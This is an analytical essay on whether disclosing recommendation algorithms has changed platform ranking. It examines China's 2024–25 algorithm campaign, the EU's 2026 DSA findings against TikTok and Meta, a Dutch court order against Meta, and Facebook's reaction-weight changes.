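On 24 November 2024 the CAC and three other national bodies launched a campaign against what they called typical algorithm problems. Jiang (2024) reports in *Campaign launched to tackle issue of algorithms* that users had long complained about repetitive recommendations. Companies had until 31 December to examine and correct their systems. Officials were to check the results in January and finish a deeper assessment by 14 February 2025, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*.

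The regulators gave companies a checklist, which Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao describes in a guide to compliance. It combined disclosure with direct instructions about ranking:

| Demand | What it governs |
|---|---|
| Let users see and manage the interest labels behind their recommendations | User controls |
| Offer an easy way to switch off personalisation, and don't keep prompting users to switch it on again | User controls |
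| Show less of a type of content after a user presses "Not interested" | Ranking |
| Remove duplicates and space out similar items | Ranking |
| Publish the principles and main factors behind trending lists, with examples | Disclosure |
| Keep logs of trending lists for inspectors | Records for the regulator |

A company that followed the checklist would have both published more about its algorithms and changed them within the same few months, even if nobody outside the company had read what it published.

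The companies responded quickly. Meituan published its algorithm rules in late December, and Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app, explained its recommendations in a post on 3 January, as Global Times' *Douyin to launch safety & trust center to boost algorithm transparency* (2025) reports. Douyin's steps were spread over a year:

- On 3 January 2025 it announced ten measures, including a "safety and trust center".
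- On 30 March it opened the center's website, with an explanation of its recommendation algorithm.
- By 22 May it had added a tool that shows users what they have recently watched and lets them adjust their preferences.
- On 22 January 2026 it announced ten more measures, including changes to the algorithm to deal with "anger bait".

Douyin gave users more control after publishing the explanation, but the checklist had already called for this kind of control in November, so the official instruction better explains the change. The publication was also part of an official programme. Douyin's president announced the website at a national media forum (EqualOcean's *TikTok Reveals Algorithm Principles for the First Time* (2025)). At the same forum, a CAC department hosted a session on algorithms and "mainstream values", which Douyin helped to organise, according to Guangming Online.

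The CAC reported its results on 22 May 2025. It cited Douyin's tool and a similar one at Xiaohongshu, which has an "Explore More" button for leaving an information cocoon. It also said that Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and the video site Bilibili had made their content more varied and their algorithms more transparent. But a CAC official conceded that some features did not work well and that the quality of recommendations was still low, so feeds fell short of public expectations (Yicai Global). This admission is more credible than the list of successes, because the CAC had an interest in presenting its campaign as effective.

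Most of the specific changes were new controls, which could make a difference to people who use them but don't show that the default feed became more varied. Nobody seems to have independently measured whether it did and published the results. Zhang, Yan and Zhang developed a suitable method in 2022, when they tracked how quickly items matching a test account's interests filled its feed. Repeating their experiment now would give a rough comparison, although more than two years of other changes separate the 2022 results from the campaign. Testing a single feature would be easier. Researchers could train pairs of accounts in the same way, press "Explore More" on one account in each pair, and compare the two feeds over the following week.

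The platforms might also have introduced such controls for commercial reasons. Instagram, which the Chinese checklist doesn't cover, launched a tool called "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025 and extended it in June 2026. The tool lets users see and change the topics behind their recommendations (*Social media’s next evolution* (2026)). This suggests that companies may see some benefit in asking people what they want to watch, although the comparison is imperfect because Meta was under regulatory pressure of its own in Europe.

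### Ranking changes that Chinese platforms reported

Weibo has described a change to its ranking more specifically than most platforms have. Its chief executive, Wang Gaofei, told a forum in March 2025 that news organisations could label their posts as, for example, original reporting or an official response, and that Weibo then gave original content more weight in its recommendations. According to Guangming Online's report of his speech, the number of top-ten trending topics hosted by news organisations rose by 90% in the second half of 2024.

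These are the company's own figures, and they don't isolate the effect of the extra weight, since Weibo was also promoting such topics in its trending list. The scheme began in 2024, apparently before the campaign, and closely matches the existing duty to display "mainstream" content prominently. Nothing suggests that Weibo started the scheme because users had read about its algorithm. Weibo later added short explanatory labels to trending terms, but regulators had previously summoned the company, according to Wang Xiaowei of the Securities Times.

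Kuaishou announced a "positive algorithm" that would favour trustworthy and high-quality videos, with 1 billion yuan in cash incentives planned for 2025. It also promised to explain its algorithm in accessible terms and regularly report changes to it. Sixth Tone's *Positive Spin* links these pledges to a warning in November from the public security authorities, who had penalised platforms over weak protections for minors. Some users criticised the disclosures as vague.

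In January 2026, Douyin said it would optimise its algorithm against anger bait by looking at both videos and the comments on them (gmt8press' *Douyin* (2026)). It could do this by changing its scoring weights so that a predicted comment counts for less when the comments are likely to be hostile. It could also have a separate model detect and demote anger-bait videos, which could leave the weights unchanged. The announcement doesn't make clear which method Douyin chose, and it contains no figure that an outsider could later check.

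The CAC's more recent results don't help answer this question. In May 2026 it reported "tangible progress" from another national campaign, but that campaign covered food delivery, ride-hailing, online shopping and similar services (Xinhua, *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms*, 2026).

### The European Commission's findings on TikTok and Meta

The European Commission issued three preliminary findings in 2026 that call for changes to recommenders:

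| Date | Service | Subject | Change sought to the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | "Adapting" it, with no details in the announcement |
| 10 July | Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Making it "less engagement-oriented" |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" of similar videos | Relying more on users' stated preferences and no longer using viewing time as an indicator |

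All three concern the duties under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA to assess and reduce the risks a platform creates. None is about a platform describing its recommender's main parameters badly under Article 27.

The evidence also came mostly from elsewhere. For the February finding, the Commission lists TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to requests for information, scientific research and interviews with experts (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026)). It gives almost the same list for Meta (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026)). The Commission criticised both companies for disregarding how much time minors spent on their apps at night. At a briefing on the February finding, a spokesperson said that 7% of children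 aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on TikTok (European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026)), which even a complete scoring formula would not have revealed.

Risk assessments are also a form of disclosure, because very large platforms must publish them after removing sensitive information. Isola's *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment. In that assessment, TikTok acknowledged that personalised recommendations may narrow what people see, and that repeated exposure to some themes can harm their well-being even when no single video breaks the rules. TikTok called such material "Concentrated Content" and said that its "dispersion" models avoid recommending a series of similar videos.

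TikTok did not say how much repetition these models allow. It rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removal figures can't show whether it works. By publishing the assessment, TikTok put on record that it acknowledged the risk and unintentionally let outsiders see this flaw in its evidence.

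TikTok may have had much better evidence. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, it kept a control group of about 10% of its users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in February 2022 (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Comparing that group with other users would have shown how much the changes reduced repetition, which the published assessment left out. A leak, rather than anything TikTok had to publish, led American senators to demand answers from the company about the case in August 2026.

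For the November finding, officials said they had obtained internal documents and data, and had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. One official told Martin that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

The European Commission concluded that pressing "Not interested" may not be enough to change a TikTok feed, because the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something (Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026)). TikTok's published explanation doesn't compare the two signals. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues partly support the Commission, since a rejected topic returned in five of 15 cases once the accounts began watching it again. But this could happen under many different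 weightings of the two signals. The Commission may have stronger internal evidence, but it has kept its testing methods secret to stop platforms gaming them, so outsiders can't yet judge how it reached its conclusion.

TikTok dismissed the February findings as "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026)) and pointed to tools such as screen time limits and sleep reminders (Star Tribune). It called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026)). The Meta finding also has critics outside the company. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) describes the finding's legal basis as contestable and argues that the finding is better understood as a strategic and symbolic move.

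### What dropping viewing time would mean

The Commission's demand that TikTok stop using viewing time is unusually specific, but TikTok could comply in two very different ways. It could stop using past viewing time as an input to its recommender, or it could stop using the recommender to predict future viewing time.

If TikTok only stopped using past viewing time as an input, it could still predict future viewing time from likes, follows and searches, and rank videos by that prediction. The feed would respond more to deliberate choices, but its objective would be the same. If TikTok also removed predicted viewing time from the scoring formula, the scoring objective would change. But TikTok could still use time spent in the app to decide which changes to launch, and engineers would then keep whichever new weights increased it.

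Outside researchers could check part of this with two test accounts that like the same videos, where one watches cooking videos to the end and the other skips them after a second. If TikTok no longer used viewing time as an input, the two feeds should differ no more than those of two accounts that behaved identically. Researchers would need to run the test before and after any change. The prediction target would be harder to check from outside, so the Commission would probably have to inspect the formula, which it did not need to do during the investigation.

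No final decision has yet required TikTok to change its feed. The proceedings began on 19 February 2024, and the November finding was the fifth preliminary one against the company, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The centre, a German digital rights group, argues that the Commission could already order interim measures if it sees a risk of serious harm to users. The Commission says it wants to fix the problem rather than impose a fine, and that TikTok has been cooperative so far, according to Stroebele Romero's *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (2026). In December 2025 the Commission closed another part of the case, on advertising transparency, by accepting binding commitments.

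If TikTok changes its feed, it could be for several reasons. It faces a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which the German group estimates at around €10 billion if the Commission counts the revenue of its parent company, ByteDance. It also faces American lawsuits and a proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely only on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. A confidential inquiry may therefore change the law for every platform, which would be a larger effect than any published description has had so far.

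### The Amsterdam order against Meta

In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make its feeds without profiling easier to choose and to keep. The ruling was narrower than the Commission's demands. Meta said at the time that it would appeal.

Published descriptions seem to have contributed little to the case against Meta, because Bits of Freedom, which brought it, could see the problem in the apps. The law also gave users a right to the option itself, so the court could order Meta to respect that right without deciding whether Meta had explained its ranking properly.

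The court order concerns who receives the profiled feed, not how that feed ranks posts. Users who choose the non-profiled feed should see posts in a different sequence, while everyone else's ranking stays the same. The order's practical effect therefore depends on how many people use the option and whether their choice lasts. The ruling alone can't establish what Meta did afterwards, but someone could easily check by selecting the non-profiled feed on a number of ordinary accounts, closing the apps, and recording over several weeks whether the setting had changed.

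### Facebook's weights before and after the leak

The Facebook leak of 2021 made actual scoring weights public, but it can't have caused the largest known change, which cut the value of an angry reaction to zero. Facebook made that change a year before journalists published the weights.

Fear of exposure may still have contributed to the change, since staff discussed which weight would be easier to defend, but internal research and outside complaints are more likely causes. The change also turned out to do little harm to Facebook's metrics, whereas Zuckerberg would not remove the boost for long chains of reshares if that materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". This contrast suggests that the effect on a launch metric strongly influenced which safety changes Facebook made.

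At the end of August 2021, about two weeks before The Wall Street Journal began publishing the leaked documents, Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to the chance of a comment or share when ranking political posts. Facebook may have known that damaging articles were coming, but in February it had already begun testing ways to show people less politics.

It is harder to identify changes that the leak caused. In its current explanation of the Facebook feed, Meta says that a predicted angry reaction lowers a post's ranking, so the reaction's value seems to have gone from zero to negative at some point after September 2020. Meta gives no date for the change, and no outsider has confirmed it. Meta began publishing its system cards in 2023, but the DSA's duties started to apply to very large platforms the same year. In any case, the cards changed Meta's reporting and don't show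 that it changed its ranking.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Change | Who confirms it | Part played by disclosure | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douyin and Xiaohongshu, 2025 | New controls; effect on the default feed unknown | The companies and the CAC | Part of the same campaign | Official checklist, user demand |
| Weibo, 2024 | More weight for original posts labelled by news organisations | Its chief executive | None apparent | Rules on "mainstream" content |
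| Douyin, 2026 | Promised action against anger bait | Douyin | Unknown | Official pressure, commercial interest |
| TikTok, 2026 | None confirmed; Commission wants less reliance on viewing time | Not applicable yet | Risk assessments and internal data supported the findings | If it changes: fines, lawsuits, new law |
| Instagram and Facebook, 2026 | None confirmed; Commission wants less focus on engagement | Not applicable yet | Risk assessments and internal data supported the finding | If they change: fines, lawsuits |
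| Meta in the Netherlands, 2025 | Court ordered an easier and lasting choice of feed | The court, for the order only | None apparent | Legal right to the option |
| Facebook, 2018–2020 | Angry reaction cut from five likes to zero | Leaked documents | Possibly fear of exposure | Internal research, complaints, low cost |

The best-documented change to scoring weights is Facebook's, which outsiders know about only because an employee leaked the documents. The changes companies announced themselves were mostly new buttons or general promises. A platform could have changed its weights after publishing a description without outsiders noticing, so the lack of a clear example of disclosure prompting such a change is only weak evidence that disclosure has no effect.

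The cases are also a biased sample, because most of them attracted attention through a change or a demand for one. Suppose platforms published 50 descriptions and a related change followed three of them. Someone who collected only cases of change would find three apparent successes and miss the 47 descriptions with no visible result. The sample could also understate the effect of disclosure, because regulators' cases attract more publicity than a company quietly correcting something its own staff found while writing a disclosure.

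A change soon after a publication is weak evidence that the publication caused it. Large platforms run thousands of experiments a year, so some change will follow almost any event. The evidence would be stronger if a platform disclosed a particular weight, critics objected to it, and the platform then changed it while leaving similar weights alone. X came closest to making this possible in 2023, when it published its boosts for paying users. The boosts later disappeared from the running code, but it is unclear whether paying users lost their advantage.
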